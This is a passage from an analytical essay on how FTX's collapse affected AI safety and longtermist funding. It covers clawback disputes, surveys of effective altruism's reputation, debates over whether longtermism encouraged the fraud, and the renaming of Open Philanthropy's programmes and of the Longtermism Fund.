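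FTX's estate traced at least $6.5 million in 2022 payments to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. That was equal to about a fifth of the Future Fund's estimated total for AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena compelling the center to provide information about the payments and any contracts behind them. Such a subpoena is not an accusation of wrongdoing, but the headline linked FTX to an AI safety group almost a year after the collapse.

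Lightcone Infrastructure fared worst of the three. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where AI safety researchers publish and argue, and it had an office in Berkeley where many of them worked. Oliver Habryka, who leads it, says that it received about $4 million from FTX and had spent or legally committed almost all of it by November 2022. By early 2023 it had run out of money. He asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided barely enough to cover existing debts. Lightcone offered the FTX estate a settlement of roughly $700,000 to $900,000 from its cash and assets. The estate refused without a counter-offer and sued in 2024. Its claim also included $1 million that FTX had deposited for a property purchase. Habryka maintains that this money never belonged to Lightcone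 and was sitting untouched with the company that had handled the sale.

Critics on the EA Forum asked Habryka why he had not given the money back and why he had ignored some of the estate's letters in 2023. He answered that every lawyer he consulted had told him not to reply yet, and that he now thought this advice was a mistake. One commenter, who seemed to know bankruptcy law well, sympathised with Lightcone but pointed out that its charitable work had benefited from the $4 million, while the people whose money it was had got nothing for it.

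The largest repayment among organisations close to AI safety came from Effective Ventures, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates* that its British and American branches had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, all that they had received from FTX in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, said in a notice that it had also returned all its FTX money.

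Most charities funded by FTX never went to court. A member of Open Philanthropy's legal team explained in *FTX Examiner Report* that FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations and that its estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them. The estate's lawyers had decided that the smallest donations were not worth the cost of recovering, but many people with grants below $50,000 had received demand letters and remained unsure for two years whether they were safe. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reported that the deadline for new claims had passed in November 2024, except for grantees whom the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend it.

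### The financial damage

The Future Fund had committed $210 million in about six months. That rate, $420 million a year, was roughly what all donors connected with effective altruism were giving in 2021, so its closure in theory removed about half of the movement's potential giving. AI safety lost a funder on course to provide perhaps $60 million a year. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that it had a shortfall of about $450,000 a month.

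But the biggest funder, Open Philanthropy, was unharmed. Its wealth came from Facebook shares, and its AI safety staff were limited more by time to assess grants than by money to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave more in 2023. The sums involved now look modest. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a single AI safety laboratory, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, about as much as the Future Fund had promised the whole field. The financial damage hurt particular groups for a year or two, but it cannot explain why organisations with secure funding were still changing how they described themselves in 2024 and 2025.

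### The damage to reputation

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so FTX's collapse could not have damaged their opinion of it. Rethink Priorities surveyed the American public before and after the collapse, and *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* summarised the results alongside evidence from universities. Of the 233 respondents who had heard of effective altruism, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when the researchers asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it. Allowing for sampling error, the true share was probably between 3% and 9%.

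One reader objected that neither question would identify everyone whose opinion had fallen. Someone might have heard of effective altruism from a friend in 2019, describe it accurately, and think much less of it because of FTX. The criticism is fair, but results from universities also suggest that FTX had little effect. Organisers of student groups rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10 on average. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had noticed no effect, though one thought this might change by the autumn.

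People inside the movement took the collapse harder. Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in December 2022 and found that their satisfaction with the movement had fallen by a small but statistically significant amount, though it was still positive on average. About half of respondents had new concerns about the movement's central organisations, leaders or norms. A follow-up survey a year later found that trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further. In that survey, 46% wanted the movement to change more in response to FTX than it already had, while 26% disagreed. 41% thought effective altruism had a "vacuum of leadership", while 22% did not.

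These figures concern effective altruism as a whole and do not show what people thought of longtermism or AI safety separately. An organisation that stopped using the word "longtermism" in 2023 therefore could not have cited a survey showing that the public disliked it. Journalists, officials and prospective staff were much more likely than the average American to have followed the FTX story, so their views may have differed from the public's.

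The movement's members had better grounds for complaint than the public did, because some of its leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried. In 2018 much of Alameda's early staff had left together after a bitter dispute with him. Below Beckstead and colleagues' resignation statement on the Forum, several of those who had left described him as reckless with money, and one recalled telling at least a handful of people that he belonged in a jail cell. Habryka wrote there that almost everyone he had consulted told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, although none of them expected large-scale fraud. Habryka still took the grants, partly because he thought it better to spend the money of someone he distrusted and leave better funders with more to give to others.

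The law firm Mintz later investigated for Effective Ventures, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the crimes. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of criminal activity was not the only concern. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, so outsiders still cannot tell exactly which leaders heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried's character or what they did about them.

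### Why critics blamed longtermism

Bankman-Fried became an effective altruist at about 20, when he decided to earn as much as he could and give it away. Hardly anyone used the word "longtermism" then. Yet Vice's *OK, WTF Is Longtermism* called longtermism the ideology "that led to the FTX collapse", and many other critics singled it out too.

Timing was partly responsible. The Future Fund's team resigned 12 weeks after the launch of *What We Owe the Future*, when many readers were still new to longtermism. MacAskill, who had explained the idea on television, was also a friend and mentor of Bankman-Fried and an adviser to the fund. He wrote on Twitter that he did not know which was stronger, his rage at Bankman-Fried or his "sadness and self-hatred for falling for this deception". The magazine *The Philosopher* observed that the *New Yorker*, *TIME* and the *Guardian* were now publishing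 critical pieces. In August, the *New Yorker* and *TIME* had given the movement long and often sympathetic coverage.

Critics also argued that longtermist reasoning made the fraud more likely. Their argument starts with how much risk a philanthropist should take. Suppose he has $10 billion and can take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. If he planned to spend the money on himself, he would refuse, because a second $10 billion would hardly make him happier. But if each dollar given to charity does as much good as the last, he should accept, because the bet is worth $10.2 billion on average. By the same logic, he should accept every time the bet is offered. After ten rounds he would have about $12.2 billion on average, but that average comes from a 0.12% chance of having about $10 trillion and a 99.88% chance of having nothing.

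Bankman-Fried publicly accepted this reasoning. In early 2022, Tyler Cowen asked him whether a "Benthamite", or utilitarian, should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He said yes and agreed, with some caveats, to keep playing a version of the bet with the Earth at stake. In a comment under the resignation statement, a former Alameda employee recalled that Bankman-Fried had bet the whole company on starting FTX while giving it less than a 20% chance of paying off.

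The argument then uses longtermism to raise the stakes. If a dollar spent on preventing extinction saves one future life in expectation, a billion dollars saves a billion. Almost any harm to the people who supply the money, including robbing them, looks small by comparison. In Salon's *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about longtermism* (2022), Torres claimed to have warned for years that longtermism could "justify" things much worse than fraud. Torres distinguished the moderate version in MacAskill's book from a radical one. The argument depends on the radical version, which is close to strong longtermism.

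### The replies

The argument works just as well without future people. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, a billion stolen dollars would save 200,000 people who are alive today, and a sufficiently crude utilitarian could approve of that theft too. The premises that lead to the crime are that only outcomes matter, that stealing is allowed if the outcome is good enough, and that the thief can judge this reliably. None of them is longtermist. Longtermism is a claim about which outcomes are important, and someone can accept it while believing that theft is wrong whatever it pays for. Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and defended neutrality about risk on utilitarian grounds.

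Greaves and MacAskill's argument that people ought to act on strong longtermism covers only choices in which nobody has to break a serious moral constraint, and taking customers' deposits plainly breaks one. Torres still has a point about the radical version of longtermism. Many people who believe in moral constraints also believe that they give way when enough is at stake, so that one may lie to prevent a massacre, for instance. If the stakes are always 100 trillion lives, such a constraint might always give way. Longtermism may therefore weaken the ordinary protection against doing harm for a good cause, but only for someone who already thinks that constraints can give way and who trusts very large expected values.

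Fraud was also a bad bet on utilitarian terms. One Forum commenter argued that Bankman-Fried seemed to assume that the worst result of a gamble was ending up with nothing. He could do much worse by ruining his customers and discrediting the causes he supported. If losing the bet above wipes out the $10 billion and also does $5 billion of damage to other people, the average result falls from $10.2 billion to about $7.8 billion, so he should keep the money he has.

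Even an honest philanthropist should not have been risk-neutral when funding AI safety. The field was still small in 2022, with too few people who could assess grants or use them well. The first $100 million a year would have paid for the best available projects, and the tenth $100 million for much weaker ones. If additional money does less and less good, a certain $10 billion is worth more than a 51% chance of $20 billion, however many people might live in the future.

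It is also unclear how much the philosophy explains. According to someone who left Alameda in 2018, the firm had made roughly $10–30 million by exploiting a gap between bitcoin prices in Japan and elsewhere, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement. This was four years before the Future Fund existed. The same person thought that Bankman-Fried's faults had nothing to do with effective altruism and that he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, but advised readers to give this impression hardly any weight. Daily Nous (2022), a news site for philosophers, hosted a debate over whether the movement's ethics had made it easier to excuse harmful means. Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud could not establish whether he would have done the same with different beliefs.

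Two other criticisms do not depend on his motives. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary treats FTX as one episode in a longer story. She argues that longtermism inherits from effective altruism a faith in existing economic tools as a cure for social problems, and so gets in the way of movements that want to change the economic system. *The Philosopher* calls this a problem of "dirty hands". On that view, a movement that takes its money from billionaires is compromised even when the billionaires are honest. The reply has to be that the work does enough good to justify the source of the money.

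The computer scientist Timnit Gebru applied a similar criticism directly to AI safety in *Wired* in November 2022. She argued that effective altruists' money, including Bankman-Fried's, was promoting a harmful kind of AI research in the name of saving humanity, and that people who said they feared powerful AI were helping to build it. This was a more serious problem for AI safety groups than the argument about reckless bets, because neither returning FTX's grants nor giving up longtermism would resolve it. Crary expected longtermism to survive the scandal, writing in 2023 that it was still well funded and well placed to repair its reputation. Three years later, her published talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary 2026) criticized the AI industry.

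## Open Philanthropy's move from longtermism to catastrophic risks

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder of AI safety, so other groups had reason to notice how it described its work. Between 2021 and 2025 it changed six names, including its own.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | "Near-termist" portfolio | Global Health and Wellbeing |
| Between May and November 2023 | Longtermism portfolio | Global Catastrophic Risks |
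| 2023 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| Between March 2024 and November 2025 | Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing) | Effective Giving & Careers |
| 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |

### The stated reasons

Open Philanthropy first renamed the half of its work that was not longtermist. In mid-2021 Holden Karnofsky announced that Alexander Berger would join him as co-chief executive, and that Berger's half of the organisation would call its work "Global Health and Wellbeing" instead of "near-termist". Open Philanthropy said that the new name described what the grants were trying to achieve, and that the old one wrongly suggested that people who worked on malaria or farm animals did not value future generations.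 Karnofsky's half remained "longtermist". He explained the division largely in terms of evidence, saying that Berger's team could expect recognisable results within about ten years, while some premises behind the longtermist grants might not become clear for decades.

Open Philanthropy renamed its Longtermism portfolio the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio between May and November 2023. Berger still wrote of "our Longtermism portfolio" in his annual review on 10 May, but that autumn a newsletter advertised more than 20 jobs in the "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio", with a deadline of 27 November. Berger (2024) explained the change in a footnote to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* the following March, writing that risks from AI and engineered pandemics "aren't only 'long-term' issues", because both could threaten many lives in the near future. The new name was also a return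 to the heading Open Philanthropy had used for AI in 2015.

The team that paid for student groups, courses and careers advice changed its name in the same year. Open Philanthropy's page on the team gives the old name but no reason for dropping it. In 2021 Karnofsky described this work as increasing the number of people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future. The page now describes it as increasing the number who aim to prevent catastrophes that "could endanger billions of people". That is a serious aim even if one counts only the eight billion people now alive, although the page also mentions protecting the future of human civilization.

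A smaller team, which funded groups that raise money for global health charities, still had "Effective Altruism" in its name in March 2024. By November 2025 it was called Effective Giving & Careers. After that change, no programme had "longtermism" or "effective altruism" in its name.

Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme in 2025 to correct an impression that it opposed AI or technology in general. It said its view of the danger had not changed and that the vast majority of its AI grants would still go towards preventing catastrophes. But it was also considering work on what it called "better futures", which aims to secure the best outcomes from AI as well as avoid the worst. Some of those outcomes, such as faster medical research, would benefit people alive today. Others amount to trajectory change, the part of longtermism that is hardest to defend without caring about distant generations.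 So the change may have moved the programme slightly back towards longtermism.

The last change, from the name Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving, had the longest explanation. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation had mostly served as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and now wanted to advise many donors. The old name referred partly to an unusual openness, such as publishing notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, which the organisation had given up as it grew. People also confused it with other bodies, and some journalists had arrived at meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI. In a Vox interview, reposted by QOSHE as *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Berger said the new name was not an attempt to solve a problem. Vox's introduction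 called the organisation "inescapably associated" with effective altruism, which neither of the organisation's announcements that day mentioned.

There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to loosen its association with effective altruism. In March 2024 Berger listed his priorities for the year, which included hiring a head of communications to revise how the organization presented itself and gaining "a little more independence from a community and brand" that it could not control. The person he hired that summer began the review that led to the new name. But the official reason for the change, that the organization was working with more donors, was also true. Berger's essay *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) reports that donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. According to The Chronicle of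 Philanthropy, most of the outside money went to global health, so AI safety still depended heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel, who led the longtermist community team, had argued for new language in a memo for a July 2022 retreat, a month before *What We Owe the Future* came out and four months before FTX failed. Zabel (2023) published the memo as *EA and Longtermism* the following June, with light edits and a few bracketed notes on what had changed. She offered it as her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position.

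Zabel thought that reducing existential risk was probably the most important work anyone could do, and that this view no longer depended on accepting effective altruism or longtermism. She therefore wanted recruiters to talk more about the risks themselves and about how soon AI might transform the world.

Most of Zabel's colleagues had started with effective altruism, moved on to arguments about the far future, and only then arrived at AI and pandemics. Zabel asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of this history and learning that such dangers might be close. She doubted that anyone would then recruit people by first teaching them two demanding philosophies, rather than simply trying to convince them that the risks were large and near. Her version of the message was that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people were being reckless with technology.

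This depends on AI timelines, the estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose it has a 10% chance of killing everyone whenever it comes. If it comes in 100 years, hardly anyone alive today will still be living, so a person who cares only about the present generation has little reason to work on the risk. If it comes in ten years, nearly everyone that person knows faces the same 10% risk. A longtermist has a strong reason to act in both cases. Shorter timelines therefore make longtermism less necessary as a reason to work on AI risk, though no less true. Zabel accepted that the case for her proposal would have looked much weaker ten years earlier.

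She listed what had changed since then. AI had improved quickly and visibly, and more credible people were arguing for concern. The COVID-19 pandemic had made man-made pandemics easier to imagine, and many respected institutions had handled it badly, so fewer people could assume that competent experts had everything under control. She suggested more tentatively that Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and the war in Ukraine had made people used to sudden upheaval. In 2023 she added that AI's progress now seemed to her more important than everything else on the list. She also expected that if timelines became very short and well-known people began raising the alarm, introducing people to the issue through effective altruism would seem out of touch.

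Some of Zabel's other reasons had nothing to do with timelines. She felt uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement for doing good while expecting them to end up working on one or two problems. Newcomers who expected an accessible way of being a good person could be disappointed to find the movement elitist and far from its roots. Members who worked on global health or animal welfare complained that the focus on existential risk was damaging their reputations and taking over their conferences, so separate brands might help them too. Zabel also pointed out that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and animal welfare, and she saw no reason why existential risk should be different.

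Her strongest counterargument was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or pandemics who had joined because of existential risk alone. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism, even allowing for how much recruiting the movement had done, though by 2023 she thought this was less true. The movement's work for the global poor also made its stranger causes seem more respectable, but she believed this advantage had shrunk or disappeared over the previous year. Some people she consulted also wanted altruists who cared about the whole world to be involved in developing powerful technology.

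Zabel suggested a "medium-sized reallocation" away from recruitment through effective altruism for a few years, rather than an end to it. She did not object to using the two terms where they were accurate. She also said that reducing existential risk would not always serve the goals of effective altruists. For example, the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing AI from escaping human control, and the two aims might conflict. Someone recruited only to prevent extinction would then be less helpful than someone who shared the wider values.

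Many commenters agreed with her, but two raised the problem Nanda had acknowledged in 2022, that people recruited for a conclusion may never learn the method behind it and so may not change focus when priorities change. One of them also remarked that people have an incentive not to disagree with a funder in public. A third doubted that fear of extinction could sustain a movement, arguing that lasting movements, such as religions and the civil rights movement, have deep ideas behind them.

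Zabel's point about honesty also counts against her position. One commenter wrote that recruiters may be misleading people if they lead with reasons they do not themselves find the most compelling. Recruiters can avoid this fairly easily by saying which argument persuaded them and then offering others, but those persuaded by longtermism would have to mention it.

The commenter Arepo objected to the term "existential risk", arguing that if the appeal is that listeners and their families might die, it applies equally to a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills 90% of humanity, and the people making the appeal mostly did not work on those. Another commenter, Vanessa, had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission without being a longtermist. For her, an event that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction, because everyone she loved would probably be dead. A longtermist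 would think it far less bad, because the some 800,000 survivors might rebuild.

The name Open Philanthropy chose, "Global Catastrophic Risks", partly meets Arepo's objection because it covers disasters that people could survive. But although the name was broader, the list of dangers stayed the same. The programmes under it were AI, biosecurity, forecasting and the community team, with none for nuclear war.

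The memo is good evidence about motive because Zabel wrote it for insiders, before FTX's collapse gave anyone a reason to be embarrassed, and it contains the same reason Berger later gave publicly, that the danger is near. It doesn't prove her argument caused the changes, since Open Philanthropy has not published when or how it decided on them.

Another commenter, Nathan Young, was frustrated that so many people had just learned the word "longtermism", and often misunderstood it, when even many effective altruists no longer thought it a high priority. He wanted somebody to admit the mistake. Someone replied that longtermism might no longer be a priority for recruitment but was still fundamental to how people chose what to work on.

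### Where the money went

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began an internal review of how it divided its money between its two halves. It decided to try to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. It also reduced its support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. Its other global health programmes kept their budgets or grew.

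Berger gave three main reasons.

1. Open Philanthropy was poorer. Its available assets fell by about half in 2022, mostly because of the price of Facebook shares, and had recovered only half of the loss by early 2024. A poorer funder has to set a higher standard for grants. Many health grants had been only just good enough, so a slightly higher standard excluded a lot of them. Grants on catastrophic risks varied more, and the best were still far above the line.
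2. The FTX Future Fund was gone. Open Philanthropy had expected it to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and its collapse more than halved the money that Open Philanthropy expected the field to receive in future. As a rule of thumb, Open Philanthropy assumes that halving a field's funding doubles the good that an additional dollar does there.
3. AI had become more pressing. Governments were passing laws and setting up safety institutes, so grants could achieve more. Berger had also come to expect AI to change the world more than he previously thought.

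None of these three reasons involves future generations. A donor who cared only about people alive today, and already thought that AI might kill many of them, could accept them all. Longtermism may still have had an influence, because the review started from budgets that longtermism had helped to set. Coefficient Giving still divides its money among several "worldviews" (sets of moral and factual assumptions), one of which could easily be longtermist.

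The timing also gives little reason to think that the new names increased spending. Grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, when Open Philanthropy called them longtermist, and hardly grew in 2023, the year it dropped the word. The number of staff working on them had only doubled between 2019 and 2022, and Berger blamed slow hiring for missed opportunities. The jobs in the autumn newsletter were his attempt to catch up.

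The annual reviews for 2022 and 2023 do not give totals for each programme, so a comparison must rely mainly on the grants they describe. In AI, the 2022 review named Redwood Research, the Center for a New American Security and several projects on understanding and aligning deep learning systems. The 2023 review and the newsletter named the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and AI Impacts, which surveys researchers. Open Philanthropy also invited proposals for tests of what AI agents can do. The later grants and the call for proposals suggest more attention to the AI systems that companies were then releasing, as one would expect after the launch of ChatGPT. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, says about $50 million was committed to technical AI safety in 2024.

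Biosecurity funding changed even less. Both before and after the name change, Open Philanthropy funded work on far-UVC light, which can kill germs in the air of an occupied room. It also supported policy groups and universities throughout.

The community grants are the most revealing, because the team that made them had dropped both "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from its title. In 2022 it funded 80,000 Hours, translations of writing about effective altruism, the course provider BlueDot Impact and *Asterisk*, a magazine on related subjects. In 2023 it was still funding careers advice, education, media and university groups, along with projects that had lost their FTX grants. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy* (2023) records about $4 million that December for a body that advises donors who want to do the most good possible. It places the grant under "growing and empowering the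 community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", though a year earlier the same grant would have fitted under effective altruism.

For most grantees, then, mostly the label changed. According to the team's page, newcomers now have to care about preventing catastrophes but need not share a view about the long-run future. This was more a change of emphasis than a new policy, because Karnofsky had already said in 2021 that the team's efforts were not limited to effective altruists.

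### The 2024 withdrawals

Reputation had begun to affect Open Philanthropy's decisions by early 2024. Open Philanthropy had paid for Wytham Abbey, a grand building in Oxford that Effective Ventures used for conferences, and now asked for it to be sold. Berger gave a financial reason for the sale, which was that the grant dated from a time when FTX made money seem plentiful and no longer met the higher standard. He also regretted not opposing the grant at the start, because he had overlooked how an "effective altruist castle" would embarrass people who had no part in the decision. He wanted to be stricter about anything that might look extravagant. In the same review, he warned that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved and that their views would now shape some choices his staff used to make alone.

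That June, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few subjects, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. If it was giving about $750 million a year, as Open Philanthropy was in 2023, these subjects received less than $38 million a year. The foundation said that working on so many things had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted to concentrate on those its leaders believed in and had time for. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

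Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, passed the news on to the EA Forum and apologised to the grantees. He mentioned that his staff had hoped to explore whether digital minds could matter morally, but that Good Ventures would not fund this. Neither organisation published a full list of the excluded subjects, but a commenter named the ones he knew of: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* confirms that wild animals were excluded. In a later Forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone from Rethink Priorities reported that the money being withdrawn had supported much of its recent work, including studies of shrimp and insects. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026.

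Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value these subjects and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also thought they wanted to avoid anything that might harm their reputations or was "weird" in a way that might hurt them. He objected that Good Ventures was ruling out people as well as subjects. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported, yet he understood that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it. He called this a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and feared that researchers would learn to avoid unpopular questions.

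A year later, Habryka made the accusation more specific in a podcast interview. According to the podcast's notes, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand, 2025), he believed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, in Habryka's account, a project had to be obviously safe for the donors' image, because staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions. Van Nostrand's co-host warned in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025) that the interview was one-sided and said that the hosts had invited Open Philanthropy to respond. Habryka was also an interested party, since he had lost a major funder.

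Moskovitz had answered him at length on the Forum in 2024. He wrote that Habryka's remark about reputation and weirdness was "basically right", except that the harm affected the whole movement, not only himself and Tuna. He said that research on digital minds, for example, might make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later withdrew this statement because readers thought he was talking only about public relations.

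He said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were scarcer than money. He had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows and pigs, but he was still not convinced and preferred to leave it to someone who was. Good Ventures had withdrawn from areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". He admitted that it had cut broadly, after trying and failing to pick out individual grants.

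Moskovitz also felt responsible for what he funded. Habryka's organisation belonged to the rationalist community, a network centred on the website LessWrong whose members try to judge ideas separately from who holds them and how they sound. Moskovitz thought this habit made room for people with offensive views, and he did not want to find out again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He could not choose the community's norms, he said, "but I can control whether I fuel it". He said he would accept losing some of the good that the grants might do.

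Feeling responsible for a grant is different from worrying about reputation, because a donor who feels responsible would object to the grant even if nobody ever found out about it. But some of Moskovitz's examples were about what other people thought. When someone suggested giving the money to an independent body that could fund unusual work, he answered that the public would still hold him responsible. He also said that many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, when he had only funded a group in 2019 that backed Boudin years later, for unrelated reasons. Reputation was therefore one cause of the withdrawals, by both his account and Habryka's.

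Reputation cannot have been the only reason. A commenter pointed out that nearly all the bad press about effective altruism concerned FTX, billionaires and AI risk, and hardly any concerned shrimp or digital minds. A foundation that cared only about its image would have abandoned AI safety first. Moskovitz kept funding AI safety despite the criticism, and wanted to give it more of his attention, because he was convinced that it mattered. He was much less willing to put up with criticism for causes he doubted.

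FTX's collapse contributed indirectly. While the Future Fund existed, Moskovitz had felt other large donors were on their way, and once it was gone he became "quite fixated" on the lack of them. As almost the only large funder, he got the blame for anything the community did. He hoped his withdrawal would bring in other donors. Habryka expected the opposite, because he believed unusual research had attracted independent donors such as Jaan Tallinn in the first place.

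The change was substantive but small, and it did not follow the boundaries of longtermism. The abandoned subjects included shrimp and wild animals, which are suffering now, so caring about them requires no theory about future generations. AI safety, the largest longtermist cause, stayed. The abandoned subjects all seemed strange to outsiders, and the donors were unsure about them. Berger agreed that his staff would probably be unable to recommend a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, but thought it too early to call the effect huge.

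Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that it would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's long-run prospects. He gave no reason for the change and did not think it made a huge difference now that Open Philanthropy had other donors to approach.

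## The Longtermism Fund and other bodies that changed their names

Unlike Open Philanthropy, which had used the word "longtermism" for about half of its work, the Longtermism Fund used it for everything. It kept the name for only 15 months. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge to give away a tenth of one's income, came up with the fund and asked Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, to choose its grants. They opened it in August 2022, shortly before *What We Owe the Future* came out, because they expected longtermism to become much more popular and wanted its new supporters to have a simple way to donate. They hoped that, at best, the fund might grow like GiveWell, which directs hundreds of millions of dollars in donations a year.

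Longtermist donors could already give to the Long-Term Future Fund, but it often backed individuals and very new projects whose value was not always clear to outsiders. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) explains that Giving What We Can wanted a fund for larger projects that a newcomer could understand.

### What the fund paid for

The Longtermism Fund aimed to reduce existential and catastrophic risks and to promote and improve "key longtermist ideas". Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) announced the first four grants in December 2022, when 295 donors had given about $175,000. By the second round, described in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) in August 2023, 598 donors had given over $750,000.

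The largest grant under the old name was $220,000 to ARC Evals (now METR), which had tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities before their release. Other grants paid for research at Harvard on how AI systems work internally, a workshop on discouraging states from developing biological weapons, and a study of how a crisis might escalate to nuclear war. A donor who cared only about people alive today could have supported all of these. The only grant for promoting longtermist ideas was $30,000 to a research team at Rethink Priorities.

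The table compares the nine grants Giving What We Can listed, all made under the old name, with those Longview Philanthropy reported for 2024, the first full year under the new name. It leaves out three grants from 2023, worth $170,000, that Giving What We Can did not list.

| Cause | Longtermism Fund, December 2022 and August 2023 | Emerging Challenges Fund, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $400,000 (54%) | $733,000 (57%) |
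| Biosecurity | $240,000 (33%) | none on its own |
| Nuclear weapons | $67,000 (9%) | $210,000 (16%) |
| Longtermist ideas | $30,000 (4%) | none |
| Policy work that is mixed or hard to classify | none | $350,000 (27%) |
| Total | $737,000 | $1,293,000 |

AI's share hardly changed, although it would be higher in 2024 if some of the mixed grants were counted. Those went to a think tank advising on AI and biosecurity, a scheme placing technical experts in government, and unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. The kind of AI work funded changed more. Under the old name, all the AI money went to research and testing. In 2024 it went to six civil society groups that the European Union had invited to help draft a code of practice for its AI Act. Longview thought the fund suited these groups because they needed money quickly and their independence would be more credible if the money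 came from many donors. There was no such code to draft in 2022, so the new name probably did not cause this change.

The trend towards AI continued. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) described six grants for that year, covering AI policy in America and Europe, talks about AI and arms control, tests of AI systems, and the possible use of AI to make biological weapons.

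These figures are a better record of what Longview was willing to support in the fund's name than of what the donations achieved, because the fund often supported projects that another donor would otherwise have paid for. If a donor gave $1,000 to a laboratory that one of Longview's wealthy clients was going to support anyway, the client could give $1,000 less and spend it elsewhere. Townsend therefore also examined Longview's other grants before recommending the fund.

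### The new name

The Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023. According to the official explanation, Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest because it had started assessing Longview, one of the organisations whose advice it passed on to donors, after creating and publicising Longview's fund. It therefore gave Longview full control of the fund partway through the assessment. Townsend wrote that the handover and the new name did "not represent a material change to the fund's grantmaking", and mainly meant that Longview would now publish its own reports.

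A conflict of interest is a good reason to hand over the fund, but not to remove "longtermism" from its name. Longview could have taken over the Longtermism Fund and kept the name. Townsend gave no separate reason for the new name.

The description of the fund changed more slowly than its name. After the handover, Giving What We Can still told donors that the fund supported work "to safeguard the long-term future of humanity", though it no longer listed promoting longtermist ideas among the fund's purposes. In a later version of the fund's page, it gave the aim as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies". It also dropped the word "longtermist" from an answer about how Longview chose grants, which had referred to the most impactful "longtermist organisations". On the same page, it still told readers that donations could free up money for "other longtermist projects".

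The most informative edit was to the test for grantees. In 2022 a project needed a case that "most donors interested in longtermism" would understand, but by 2024 it needed one that "a range of donors" would appreciate. The fund had opened to serve people who had just discovered longtermism, and it was now looking for donors who might never have heard of it. This was a real change in recruitment, even though much the same people were choosing much the same sort of grants.

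### Giving What We Can's cause areas

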